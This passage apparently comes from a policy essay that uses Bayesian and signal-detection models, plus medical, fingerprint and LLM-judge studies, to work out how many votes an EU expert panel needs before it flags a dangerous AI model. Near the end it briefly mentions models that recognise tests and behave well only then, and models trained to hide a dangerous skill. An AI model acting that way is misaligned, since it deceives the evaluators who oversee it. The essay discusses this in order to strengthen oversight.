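If panelists make independent errors, we can calculate which quota does the least harm. This requires estimates of how accurate the panelists are, how common dangerous models are, and how the harm of missing a dangerous model compares with that of flagging a safe one. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives the general rule. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) gives a short proof, which the next few paragraphs follow for panelists of equal ability.

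### The best quota for independent votes

Before anyone votes, the odds that a model is dangerous are *b*/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate. If 5% of models are dangerous, the odds are 1 to 19. As in the argument for a simple majority, a vote to flag multiplies the odds by *t*/*f* and a vote against multiplies them by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*), where *t* is the member's hit rate and *f* is her false-alarm rate. In the nine-member example, these multipliers are 3.5 and 0.375.

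Sending an alert does harm if the model is safe, and staying silent does harm if it is dangerous. The panel should therefore send the alert when the odds of danger are at least as large as the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. With *k* votes to flag on a panel of *n*, the condition is:

*k* × ln(*t*/*f*) + (*n* − *k*) × ln((1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*)) ≥ ln[((1 − *b*)/*b*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

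The left side is the evidence from the votes. Its first term grows with each vote to flag, and its negative second term subtracts from the total for each vote against. The right side is how much evidence is needed to flag a model. It rises if dangerous models are rarer or false alarms are worse, and falls if misses are worse. The best quota is the smallest *k* that satisfies the condition.

Suppose 5% of models are dangerous and the two errors are equally costly. The bar is then ln 19, or 2.94. Each vote to flag adds 1.25 and each vote against subtracts 0.98. Five votes to flag and four against total 2.34, which is below the bar, while six to flag and three against total 4.57, so the best quota is six of nine.

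If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the bar drops to ln 0.19, or −1.66. Three votes come to −2.13, which is below the bar, and four come to 0.11, which is above it, so the best quota is four. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the bar drops to −3.96 and three votes are enough.

The next table adds up the harm directly to check these answers. In its scenario, the panel reviews 100 models, five of them dangerous, and each false alarm counts as one unit of harm.

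| Votes needed | Alerts that are true | Harm if a miss counts 1 | Harm if a miss counts 10 | Harm if a miss counts 100 | Harm if a miss counts 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 9 | 9% | 53.6 | 53.6 | 53.8 | 55.7 |
| 3 of 9 | 17% | 24.9 | 25.1 | 27.0 | **46.3** |
| 4 of 9 | 37% | 8.3 | 9.4 | **20.8** | 135 |
| 5 of 9 | 71% | 2.4 | **6.8** | 51.3 | 496 |
| 6 of 9 | 93% | **1.6** | 13.8 | 135 | 1,352 |
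| 7 of 9 | 99% | 2.7 | 26.9 | 269 | 2,686 |

The second column gives the share of alerts that are true. With a quota of three, that share is only 17%, yet three is the best quota if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A panel's quota is therefore not necessarily too low just because most of its alerts are false.

Whether a quota is too low depends on the weakest alerts it lets through, and the average alert can hide how weak those are. With a quota of five, 71% of alerts are true, but that average includes alerts that passed with seven or eight votes. When exactly five members vote to flag a model, the chance that it is dangerous is only 35%. If both errors are equally bad, the panel should not flag those models, so the best quota is six.

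### How exact the estimates need to be

When one of the nine members switches from voting against to voting to flag, the odds that the model is dangerous rise by a factor of 3.5/0.375, or about nine. The best quota therefore moves by one vote only when the cost ratio or the prior odds of danger change about ninefold, so even rough estimates are useful. The table gives the best quota for a range of cost ratios and prior odds.

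| Share of models that are dangerous | Errors equally costly | Miss 10 times as costly | Miss 100 times as costly | Miss 1,000 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 20% | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 1% | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

Someone who thinks that between 1% and 20% of the models are dangerous, and that a miss is between 10 and 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, can rule out every quota above five, even though these ranges are wide. A supermajority is best for this panel only if dangerous models are very rare or misses are not much worse than false alarms. If 5% of models are dangerous, a supermajority is best only if a miss is less than twice as bad as a false alarm, and if 0.1% are dangerous, only if a miss is less than about 96 times as bad.

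The belief that misses are much worse than false alarms supports routine inspections as much as a low quota. At a base rate of 5%, four votes are the best quota once a miss is about 17 times as bad as a false alarm. Once a miss is more than 19 times as bad, flagging every model without a vote does less harm than flagging none. Anyone who believes that misses are 100 times as bad may be right, but they should want officials to look at every model even if there were no panel.

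For 60 independent members with the same abilities, the formula gives a threshold of 28 votes if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, 26 if a miss is 100 times as bad, and 25 if it is 1,000 times as bad. The threshold barely changes because so many independent votes would almost always make clear whether a model is dangerous. Real panelists share some of their errors, so the relative harm of each error and the share of dangerous models matter more for a real panel than in this calculation.

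Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that if a panel weights its members' votes by ability, the costs of error and the share of dangerous models affect only the quota that the weighted votes must reach. If the panel learned that dangerous models were ten times as common as it had assumed, it would need a lower quota but would have no reason to change the weights.

Doctors face the same choice when they combine several tests for one disease. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) reports that, in surveys of past COVID-19 infection, Vienna counted a person as positive only if all three tests were positive, while Santiago required only one positive out of four. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* finds that the best way to combine up to three tests depends on the probability of disease and the balance of benefit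 and harm from treatment. It covers two cancers with low prevalence and a heart condition that is common in some groups.

### Ability and criterion

The formula treats *t* and *f* as fixed, but a panelist can change both by becoming more or less willing to flag. Her hit rate depends on her ability to tell dangerous models from safe ones and on her criterion, meaning how strong the evidence must be before she votes to flag. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s to study tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar, separates the two.

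In the simplest version, each model gives the panelist an impression of danger that she could put on a scale. Safe models produce impressions that follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Dangerous models produce a curve of the same shape with a higher average, *d*. She flags a model if her impression is above her criterion, *c*. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, then:

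*f* = 1 − Φ(*c*) and *t* = 1 − Φ(*c* − *d*)

A better panelist has a larger *d*, so her two curves overlap less. A stricter one has a larger *c*, which lowers both her hit rate and her false-alarm rate. The members of the example panel have *d* = 1.37 and *c* = 0.84. In the table, only the criterion *c* changes, while *d* stays the same and the base rate stays at 5%.

| Criterion | Dangerous models each member flags | Safe models each member flags | Best quota, equal costs | Best quota, miss 100 times as costly |
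|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (0.30) | 86% | 38% | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| As in the example (0.84) | 70% | 20% | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Strict (1.62) | 40% | 5% | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

Three panels of equally able people, reviewing the same models under the same costs, need quotas that differ by five votes because their members require different amounts of evidence before voting to flag. Whether an alert should take one half or two thirds of the votes therefore can't be settled until somebody finds out how much evidence members require. The AI Act's "reason to suspect" is a lenient criterion, and members who apply it need a higher quota. But if members are stricter than the law requires, a quota of 31 votes could be far too high.

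### Why a large panel needs a quota between *f* and *t*

Condorcet's theorem gives each voter a single probability of being right, which assumes that both kinds of error are equally likely. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) works out what happens when their rates differ. The paper is about animals, such as a shoal of fish deciding whether to flee a predator, but the same mathematics applies to scientists.

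On a large panel whose members err independently, a share of about *t* will flag a dangerous model and a share of about *f* will flag a safe one. Any quota between *f* and *t* therefore separates the models almost perfectly. With a quota above *t*, the panel misses nearly every dangerous model, and with a quota below *f*, it flags nearly every safe one. A simple majority works only if one half lies between *f* and *t*.

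The strict members in the table above flag 40% of dangerous models, the same share as in the earlier example of models that behave well in tests. A panel of such members that decides by majority vote gets steadily worse as it grows.

| Members | Majority quota | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 9 | 5 | 73% |
| 21 | 11 | 83% |
| 60 | 31 | 96% |

With a quota of 15, the same 60 people would miss about 0.5% of these dangerous models and flag almost no safe ones. Together the members have plenty of evidence, but the majority rule discards it. The panel's record might not reveal this, because when only 5% of models are dangerous, a panel that never flags anything still classifies 95% of them correctly.

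Hit rates below one half occur in practice. Böttcher and colleagues cite a review in which the worst rapid COVID-19 tests detected only 34% of infected people with symptoms. If the errors of such tests were independent, going by the majority result of many tests would find fewer infections than using a single test.

The result guarantees near-perfect accuracy only for large panels. On a small panel, several quotas can lie between *f* and *t*, and choosing among them still requires the formula.

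### Allowing for rarity twice

The formula gives a higher quota when dangerous models are rare. Marshall and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the quota should usually be below one half when dangers are rare and false alarms are harmful. They assume that each person already uses the criterion that would be best if she were deciding alone. Someone who knows that danger is rare then demands strong evidence before she flags anything, so her hit rate falls below one half, and the quota has to fall too.

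In the example panel, a member deciding alone should set her criterion at 2.84 if 5% of models are dangerous and both kinds of error have equal costs. She would then flag only 7% of dangerous models and 0.2% of safe ones. If all nine members did this, the best quota would be two votes instead of six, and a majority would almost never vote to flag a model.

Both conclusions are correct, but a panel should allow for the rarity of dangerous models only once, either in members' individual judgments or in the quota. Allowing for it in the quota works better. With the nine very strict members and a quota of two, the panel still misses 87% of dangerous models, and the resulting harm is 4.4 units per 100 models. With the original members and a quota of six, it is 1.6 units. When members report only their strongest suspicions, the panel never hears about the moderate ones, which would have been convincing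 in combination.

This is a reason for the Commission to tell panelists how to vote. It could ask each member whether her own evidence points more towards danger than safety, and use the quota to account for the rarity of dangerous models and the cost of errors. Without instructions, a member will probably make some allowance for these factors herself, and nobody will know how much.

### Tests on mammograms

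*Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) tested quotas on real experts, using 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists. The mammograms came from women aged 40 to 69 in the 2000 to 2003 records of six US registries, and the researchers knew which women had cancer. Each radiologist had read the images alone and decided whether to recall each woman for more tests. On average, a single radiologist recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer and 33.6% of those without.

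The researchers then formed imaginary panels by drawing up to 15 radiologists at random and combining their decisions. They compared a simple majority, an adjustable quota, and an adjustable quota that gave better radiologists more weight. To set the quota, they randomly chose half of the images, measured the panel's average hit rate and false-alarm rate on those, and put the quota halfway between the two. They tested it on the other half, to avoid favoring a quota that only happened to suit the images used to set it. They repeated the procedure 2,500 times for each panel size, each time with a new panel and a new split of the images.

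Panels using any of the three rules found more cancers than a single radiologist and recalled fewer healthy women. On average, they also outperformed their best member. The gains levelled off at about nine readers. Majority voting found the most cancers but was the least accurate of the three rules overall, and the weighted quota was slightly more accurate than the unweighted one. Halfway between 76.2% and 33.6% is about 55%, so the halfway rule required slightly more agreement than a majority and mainly reduced false alarms.

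The researchers also set the quota according to whether they wanted the panel to find more cancers or recall fewer healthy women. When a panel of five readers had about the same false-alarm rate as a single radiologist, it found 86.1% of cancers instead of 76.2%. When it had about the same hit rate as a single radiologist, it recalled 22.6% of healthy women instead of 33.6%.

These gains are smaller than the formula would predict because readers make some of the same mistakes, as some tumours are hard for everyone to see. Five independent readers with the same average rates, deciding by majority, would find 91% of cancers and recall only 21% of healthy women, which is better than both results at once.

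The radiologists in this experiment recalled a third of the healthy women, whereas a Dutch radiologist in the screening programme described earlier would have referred 1.24% of all women. American and Dutch practice differ, but the test setting may also contribute to the gap. A radiologist who knows she is taking a test has no real patient to worry and may expect many cancers, so she may recall women on weaker evidence. A quota that suits experts in a test could therefore be too high for the same experts at work.

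### Tests on fingerprints and spines

In *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis*, Tangen, Kent and Searston (2020) gave 36 Australian police examiners and 36 novices the same 48 pairs of prints. Half of the pairs came from the same finger, and half came from different fingers but looked very similar. With 20 seconds per pair, an average expert recognised 71% of the matching pairs and wrongly declared a match for 8.5% of the non-matching pairs. Majority voting cut the experts' misses by up to 12 percentage points and their false alarms by up to 8.

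The novices recognised 71% of the matches too, but they also declared a match for half of the non-matching pairs. Majority voting raised their hit rate by up to 19 points but left their false-alarm rate at about 50%, even in groups of 35. The rule about *f* and *t* predicts this, since a quota of one half is no higher than the novices' *f*. They would have needed a supermajority to reduce their false alarms. On the few pairs without a time limit, single novices misjudged 60% of the non-matching pairs, and groups of three misjudged 79%.

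Novices and experts had the same hit rate in the timed task, so an organiser who checked only hits would have thought them equally good. Similarly, a member of an AI panel who flags every model will catch all the dangerous ones, and could look like a good judge unless someone also counts the safe models she flagged.

In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018) combined the decisions of 13 readers on 300 spinal X-rays and of 14 readers on spinal MRI scans. Majority voting reduced both misses and false alarms, though on the X-rays the reduction in misses was statistically reliable only in groups of seven or nine. When three readers differed widely in skill, the majority did worse than the best reader.

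One in six of the X-rays and about three in ten of the scans showed a serious abnormality, which Kurvers and colleagues say is much more than in ordinary practice. Half of the fingerprint pairs were matches. Experiments like these can measure how well experts tell the two kinds of case apart and whether voting helps, but they cannot show which quota is best when the danger is rare. Finding that quota requires putting the real base rate and costs of error into the formula.

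### What a vote against an alert is worth

Votes on AI models are also hard to interpret. A panelist may vote against an alert only because the model passed its tests, and passing tests for rare harms is weak evidence of safety. The formula, however, treats each vote against an alert as fairly good evidence of safety, multiplying the odds of danger by 0.375.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how little a clean test result can show. Suppose an unacceptable model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one to one in 2,000. If a model answers 520 test prompts with no harmful answers, the odds that it is unacceptable fall only to 0.77 times their earlier value. If the rates are instead one in 100 and one in 200, the odds fall to about one-fourteenth of their earlier value. The size of the test matters much less than whether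 the harm is common enough to show up in it.

Suppose votes against an alert were worth only 0.77 each and votes to flag kept their value. The best quota for the nine-member panel would drop from six to four if the two errors are equally bad, and from four to one if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. A quota that suits common harms, such as rude or biased answers, can therefore be much too high for rare and catastrophic ones.

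Better tests would make votes against flagging more informative. In another of Kaur's illustrations, a team of testers produces the harm 90% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is acceptable. One failed attempt by that team divides the odds of danger by nine. If the team succeeded 90% of the time with either kind of model, a failure would leave the odds unchanged. Panelists would need to know both success rates before treating a failed attack as reassuring.

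### What the two errors cost

In the formula, the cost of a miss is only the harm that an alert would have prevented, not all the harm that a dangerous model does. A mild response to an alert lowers the cost of a false alarm, but it also prevents less harm, so it lowers the cost of a miss too. This weakens the argument that the quota can be low because an alert merely starts an inquiry.

Suppose a dangerous model does 10,000 units of harm, and an alert only starts a short private inquiry that costs one unit and prevents a tenth of that harm. A miss then costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. If 5% of models are dangerous, the best quota is three of nine. Now suppose that every alert takes the model off the market at once. That might prevent nine tenths of the harm, but it could cost 1,000 units each time the model was safe. A miss would then cost only nine times as much as a false alarm,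 and the best quota would be five.

In the EU, the AI Office decides what follows an alert. Uuk reports that three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament, want the Commission to use all its powers over AI companies, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. If officials began routinely using the strongest of these powers after an alert, the panel would have reason to require more votes for an alert.

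It is also unclear what baseline to use when judging a model's danger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to a baseline, but they use different baselines. If a rival's model can already help someone make a virus, an alert about a second such model may prevent little. But if each new model is compared with the last one, the total danger can keep growing without any single model seeming to warrant an alert.

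Some of the disagreement is about values. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which discusses which companies should have to undergo audits, observes that people differ in whether they would rather accept needless audits or missed dangers. A company that loses a month of sales and a family that loses a relative to an attack will not agree on how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed danger, and panelists have no special expertise in deciding this. Any quota the Commission picks implies a ratio between the two errors, and the Commission could state that ratio explicitly.

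### How common dangerous models are

Kaur describes the base rates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms (how often models produce them) as "contested and largely unmeasured". The share of models that are dangerous is no better known.

The base rate in the formula is the share of dangerous models among those the panel votes on, which is probably higher than the share among all models. A panelist is likely to start work on an alert because something, such as a rumour, made her suspicious. If 1% of all models are dangerous, and such a rumour is ten times as likely to arise about a dangerous model as about a safe one, about 9% of the models she picks because of a rumour are dangerous. Members then have to vote on what they learned afterwards, because the panel will flag too many models if they count the rumour again as evidence.

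A panel that knows its own error rates could estimate the base rate from how often it sends alerts. Böttcher and colleagues extend a standard method for doing this with medical tests, called the Rogan–Gladen estimate. For a single test it is:

base rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

With a quota of five, the example panel has a hit rate of 90.1% and a false-alarm rate of 2.0%. If it flags 6.4% of the models it reviews, the estimated base rate is 5%. But when dangerous models are rare, the estimate is sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate. If the true false-alarm rate were 6% instead of 2%, the estimated base rate would be about 0.4%.

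### What data would settle the dispute

How often panelists flag dangerous and safe models affects the best quota more than anything else here, so it is the most useful missing fact. Learning it from real alerts would take far too long. Estimating one member's hit rate to within ten percentage points takes about 80 dangerous models, and a panel that reviewed 30 models a year, 5% of them dangerous, would need more than 50 years to see that many.

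A test like the one for radiologists would be much quicker. The AI Office could assemble files on models whose dangers testers already understand, including some that engineers had trained to hide a dangerous skill. Members would vote on each file independently. The organisers would use half of the files to set the quota and the other half to check it, and they should do this separately for each hazard. Most of the files should describe safe models, so that members don't flag models more readily than they would at work.

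To measure the share of models that are dangerous, officials would have to thoroughly examine a random sample of the models that nobody had flagged. Otherwise they would never find the dangerous models that the panel missed. The estimate doesn't need to be very precise, because the best quota for the nine-member panel is nearly the same whether 1% or 5% of models are dangerous.

Costs are easier to record than to compare. The AI Office could log the hours it spends on each alert and ask companies how long their releases were delayed. It could also note what each inquiry changed, because an alert about a dangerous model does little good if nobody acts on it. With those records, people who disagree about the quota could at least find out whether they disagree about the facts or about how many weeks of delay they would accept to stop one dangerous model.

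## What changes when panelists share training, information and priors

The calculations so far mostly assume that panelists make mistakes independently. But scientists who work on the same subject go to the same conferences and read the same test reports, so when one misjudges a model, the others are more likely to misjudge it too.

Similar training gives panelists the same blind spots, so they misjudge the same models. Shared information can mislead all of them. Shared priors, their beliefs about how common dangerous models are before they see any evidence, can make the whole panel too strict or too lenient. Changing the voting threshold can correct for a shared prior if somebody knows how strong it is. It can do much less about shared blind spots and almost nothing about misleading information.

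### How many votes a panel really has

When two members tend to make the same mistakes, the second vote partly repeats the first. The effective number of votes is the number of independent voters who would carry as much information as the actual panel. For *n* members it is:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between any two members' votes on models of the same kind, dangerous or safe. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always vote alike. The formula comes from survey research, where the statistician Leslie Kish used it to allow for neighbours who give similar answers. Correlation makes the share of members who vote to flag vary more from one model to the next. The denominator is the factor by which the variance of that share grows.

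| Correlation between votes | Effective votes, 9 members | Effective votes, 60 members | Limit for any panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 60 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.4 | 15.2 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.3, going from nine members to 60 adds about half a vote.

Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, restate a version of Condorcet's theorem that Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 for correlated votes. If every member has the same chance *p* of being right, *p* is above one half, and *N* is the effective number of votes, a majority is right with a probability of at least:

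*N*(*p* − ½)² / (*N*(*p* − ½)² + *p*(1 − *p*))

For independent votes, *N* grows with the panel and the guarantee approaches 100%. With a correlation of 0.3, *N* never exceeds 3.3, so for members who are right 70% of the time the guarantee never exceeds 39%. The guarantee is very cautious because the theorem uses only the correlations between pairs of members. For nine independent members it is 63%, while the true figure is 90%. But the theorem explains why adding members eventually stops helping when their votes are correlated.

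Negatively correlated errors are better than independent ones. Suppose exactly five of the nine members are right about every model, but a different five each time. Each member is then right only 56% of the time, but the majority is always right. A panel would move toward this if its members covered for each other's blind spots. Arrhenius and Markström ask whether choosing people with different basic moral outlooks could achieve this, but leave the question open.

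### What shared errors do to each quota

The model in Li and Hai is more useful for choosing a quota, because the effective number of votes doesn't show which one to use. In it, each member's impression of how dangerous an AI model is depends partly on factors that affect every member and partly on factors that affect only her. The latent correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in these impressions that comes from the shared factors. It is higher than the correlation between votes, because a yes-or-no vote discards part of the impression. In the example panel, a latent correlation of 0.5 produces a vote correlation of about 0.3.

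Suppose a huge panel has this latent correlation and each member flags 70% of dangerous models. About 77% of the members will flag a dangerous model of average difficulty, 96% will flag one that is one standard deviation easier to recognise, and only 40% will flag one that is one standard deviation harder. A majority rule misses every dangerous model that is so hard to recognise that fewer than half the members flag it, and recruiting more members of the same kind doesn't change that share.

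Li and Hai's formula gives the chance that such a panel sends an alert:

P(alert) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(*q*)) / √ρ)

*p* is the chance that one member votes to flag, *q* is the quota as a share of the panel, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ from the previous section. For a very large panel of members like those in the example, setting *p* to 0.7 gives the panel's hit rate, and setting it to 0.2 gives its false-alarm rate. If the quota is one half, Φ⁻¹(*q*) is zero, so with ρ at 0.5 the hit rate is Φ(0.524 / 0.707), or 77%.

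The table lists misses first and false alarms second.

| Latent correlation | Quota of one third | Quota of one half | Quota of two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% / 9% | 5% / 0.4% | 36% / under 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 5% / 19% | 17% / 6% | 38% / 1% |
| 0.5 | 12% / 22% | 23% / 12% | 38% / 5% |

A panel of 60 comes within about one percentage point of the bottom row, whereas it would almost always be right if its members' errors were independent.

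The nine-member panel also gets worse, as the next table shows for a latent correlation of 0.5.

| Votes needed | Missed, independent errors | Missed, shared errors | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 0.002% | 3% | 86.6% | 60% |
| 3 of 9 | 0.4% | 11% | 26.2% | 28% |
| 5 of 9 | 9.9% | 25% | 2.0% | 14% |
| 6 of 9 | 27.0% | 33% | 0.3% | 9% |
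| 7 of 9 | 53.7% | 44% | 0.03% | 5% |
| 9 of 9 | 96.0% | 74% | 0.00005% | 1% |

A single member misses 30% of dangerous models and flags 20% of safe ones, so a majority vote of nine members is now only modestly better than one expert. Extreme quotas also become less attractive. Li and Hai proved that unanimity, for example, prevents fewer false alarms as errors become more correlated.

Each vote is also weaker evidence about the model. With independent errors, one more vote to flag multiplies the odds of danger by about nine. With shared errors, it multiplies them by between 1.6 and 3.1, depending on the count. If 5% of models are dangerous, a five-to-four vote to flag means a 9% chance of danger with shared errors, compared with 35% with independent errors. A unanimous vote to flag means a 58% chance instead of more than 99.9%, and is weaker evidence than three independent votes to flag.

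When votes are weak, the best quota depends much more on how harmful each kind of error is. The next table again assumes that 5% of models are dangerous.

| | Errors equally costly | Miss 10 times as costly | Miss 100 times as costly | Miss 1,000 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best quota, independent errors | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Best quota, shared errors | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 | flag every model |

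Two people who disagree tenfold about how bad a miss is could now want quotas five votes apart, instead of about one. A panel like this one therefore needs better estimates of how bad each kind of error is than the rough ones that were good enough in the previous section. In the first column, unanimity is best mainly because the panel can prevent so little harm. Requiring unanimity results in 4.6 units of harm per 100 models, compared with five if the panel sent no alerts.

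### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Two recent experiments measured shared errors closely, but both used language models as judges. Li and Hai asked 28 models to approve or reject 1,557 items with known answers. The models checked claims against evidence, looked for a planted arithmetic error in worked solutions, reviewed short programs, and judged answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model voted four times on each item, for a total of 174,384 votes.

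Repeated votes from the same model had a median latent correlation of 1.00, and a majority of three was barely better than a single vote. For pairs of freely downloadable models from different developers, the correlation averaged about 0.6, and the middle 90% of values ran from about 0.24 to 0.85. If each judge is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of unlimited size would still make about 21% as many errors as a single judge at the low end of that range and 90% as many at the high end.

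Increasing the panel from three models to 25 helped a little on three of the tasks, cutting the combined errors by 10% to 20%, but slightly increased them on mathematics.

Li and Hai also tested whether allowing for shared errors leads to a better quota. They estimated the models' error rates and correlations from half of the items and tried the resulting quotas on the other half. Choosing the quota based on how harmful each kind of error is, while assuming errors were independent, reduced the harm by 13% compared with a majority rule. Taking the correlations into account raised the reduction to 16% and led to a different quota in about 41% of cases.

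So most of the benefit came from simply considering how bad each kind of error is. But Li and Hai weighted false alarms only between a quarter and four times as heavily as misses, after allowing for how common each kind of case was. If 5% of models are dangerous and both errors are equally bad, false alarms get 19 times the weight of misses on the same scale. In the example panel, the best quotas with and without shared errors move further apart as this weight becomes more extreme.

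Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers as judges. The main task was to decide, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which gives the nine judges 2.18 effective votes.

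The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 pairs, when fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Differences in difficulty between pairs explained only about 7% of the shortfall in accuracy.

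In two further sets of 1,000 questions, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. The effective number of votes stayed between 1.9 and 2.5 when Kohli reworded the instructions, asked the judges to reason step by step, or gave them a different kind of task. Dropping one strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the majority's accuracy by 1.3 points because its errors overlapped so much with the other judges' errors.

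Weighting the judges by accuracy, as the section on combining probabilities suggested for human panels, barely helped. The best reliable method Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Nitzan and Paroush's weights assume independent errors, and these judges' errors were far from independent.

The two experiments measure correlation differently, but their results are similar. For judges who are right 70% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of 0.39 between votes. The results differ on whether reasoning helps. Kohli's judges shared more mistakes when they reasoned step by step, while several of Li and Hai's weaker models shared fewer. Li and Hai found no clear change for the strongest models.

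### How alike human experts are

Human experts are probably less alike than language models, which learn from much of the same text. Kohli estimated that ten of the people who labelled the sentences were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. That implies a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16, which would give 60 people between about six and ten effective votes. But these people were not experts, and the comparison is biased in their favour because the majority of the same crowd decided which answers were correct.

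The fingerprint experiment described earlier gives a rough estimate of the correlation between specialists' judgments. Under Li and Hai's formula, the reductions in police examiners' misses and false alarms from majority voting both imply a latent correlation of around 0.3. Sixty such examiners judging matching prints would have about five effective votes. The exact number is unreliable because the estimate rests on only 24 matching and 24 non-matching pairs of prints, and on examiners who worked alone.

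Fingerprint examiners use established methods and find out in training whether their answers were right. People who assess AI models have newer methods and get little feedback, which could make their judgments more varied or could leave them all relying on the same few published tests. If the latent correlation on the EU panel were 0.3 and its members were as able as those in the example, the panel would fail to flag about one dangerous model in six under the 31-vote quota.

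The European Commission must appoint one to three people from each European Economic Area country, if suitable candidates apply, and at least four fifths of the members must come from those countries. It must also seek a mix of disciplines and, as far as possible, a balance of men and women. These are good reasons to trust the panel, but a varied membership doesn't guarantee independent errors. In Kohli's experiment, judges from different companies were nearly as correlated (0.39) as judges from the same company (0.44), and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies.

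A mix of disciplines probably helps more than a mix of nationalities. Professors in Lisbon and Helsinki who work on the same benchmarks may share more blind spots than a chemist and a hacker from the same town. The AI Office could check this by having members vote on the same test files proposed in the previous section, then counting how often each member is wrong and how often members are wrong together.

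Members could also become more alike by using the same AI assistant to read long technical files. If 40 of them asked one chatbot to summarise a company's evidence, an omission in the summary would affect all 40.

### When everyone reads the same misleading evidence

Even panelists with no blind spots in common can all be wrong if they rely on the same misleading evidence. In 2004 the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List analysed juries whose members all see the same evidence. They found that as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches, but does not exceed, the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Adding jurors makes the jury less likely to misread the evidence, but it doesn't supply information the evidence lacks.

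Suppose every member of a 60-person panel relies on one test report. The report makes 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe models look dangerous. Each member reads the report independently and votes to flag the model 84% of the time if it looks dangerous and 13% of the time if it looks safe. Overall, each member flags 70% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, as in the example.

This panel misses 20% of dangerous models and flags 10% of safe ones, whether the quota is 20, 31 or 40. About 50 members vote to flag when the report makes a model look dangerous, and about eight do when it makes a model look safe. Any quota well between those numbers therefore gives the same result.

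More independent evidence would make the panel more accurate. Suppose it had three independent tests of the same quality, and a different 20 members read each one. With a quota of 31 votes, the panel would miss about 11% of dangerous models and flag about 3% of safe ones, which is nearly as good as a majority of nine independent experts. The quota would also matter again, since lowering it to 20 votes would cut misses to about 2.5% and raise false alarms to about 23%.

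But three tests are independent only if different things can go wrong with them. A model that recognises when it is being tested could behave well in all three. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, lists this among the limits of its analysis and acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. To guard against this, a panel would need another kind of evidence, such as records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

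### A shared reluctance to flag

A shared prior moves every member's criterion in the same direction, as does a shared fear that a false alarm would embarrass the panel.

Suppose all nine panelists raise their criterion for flagging a model by half a standard deviation. Each then flags 51% of dangerous models and 9% of safe ones, instead of 70% and 20%. Their ability to tell dangerous models from safe ones hasn't changed, and their errors are still independent given this criterion. With a quota of five, the panel now misses 48% of dangerous models. With a quota of three, it misses 8% and flags 4% of safe models. This is close to the original panel's performance with a quota of five.

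The same method works for a panel that is too easily alarmed. The table lists misses before false alarms. "Alarmed" members have lowered their criterion by half a standard deviation.

| Members | Quota of 3 | Quota of 5 | Quota of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reluctant | 8% / 4% | 48% / 0.05% | 90% / under 0.01% |
| As in the example | 0.4% / 26% | 10% / 2% | 54% / 0.03% |
| All alarmed | under 0.01% / 70% | 0.6% / 20% | 15% / 1.5% |
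| Five reluctant, four alarmed | 0.5% / 29% | 14% / 2% | 66% / 0.02% |

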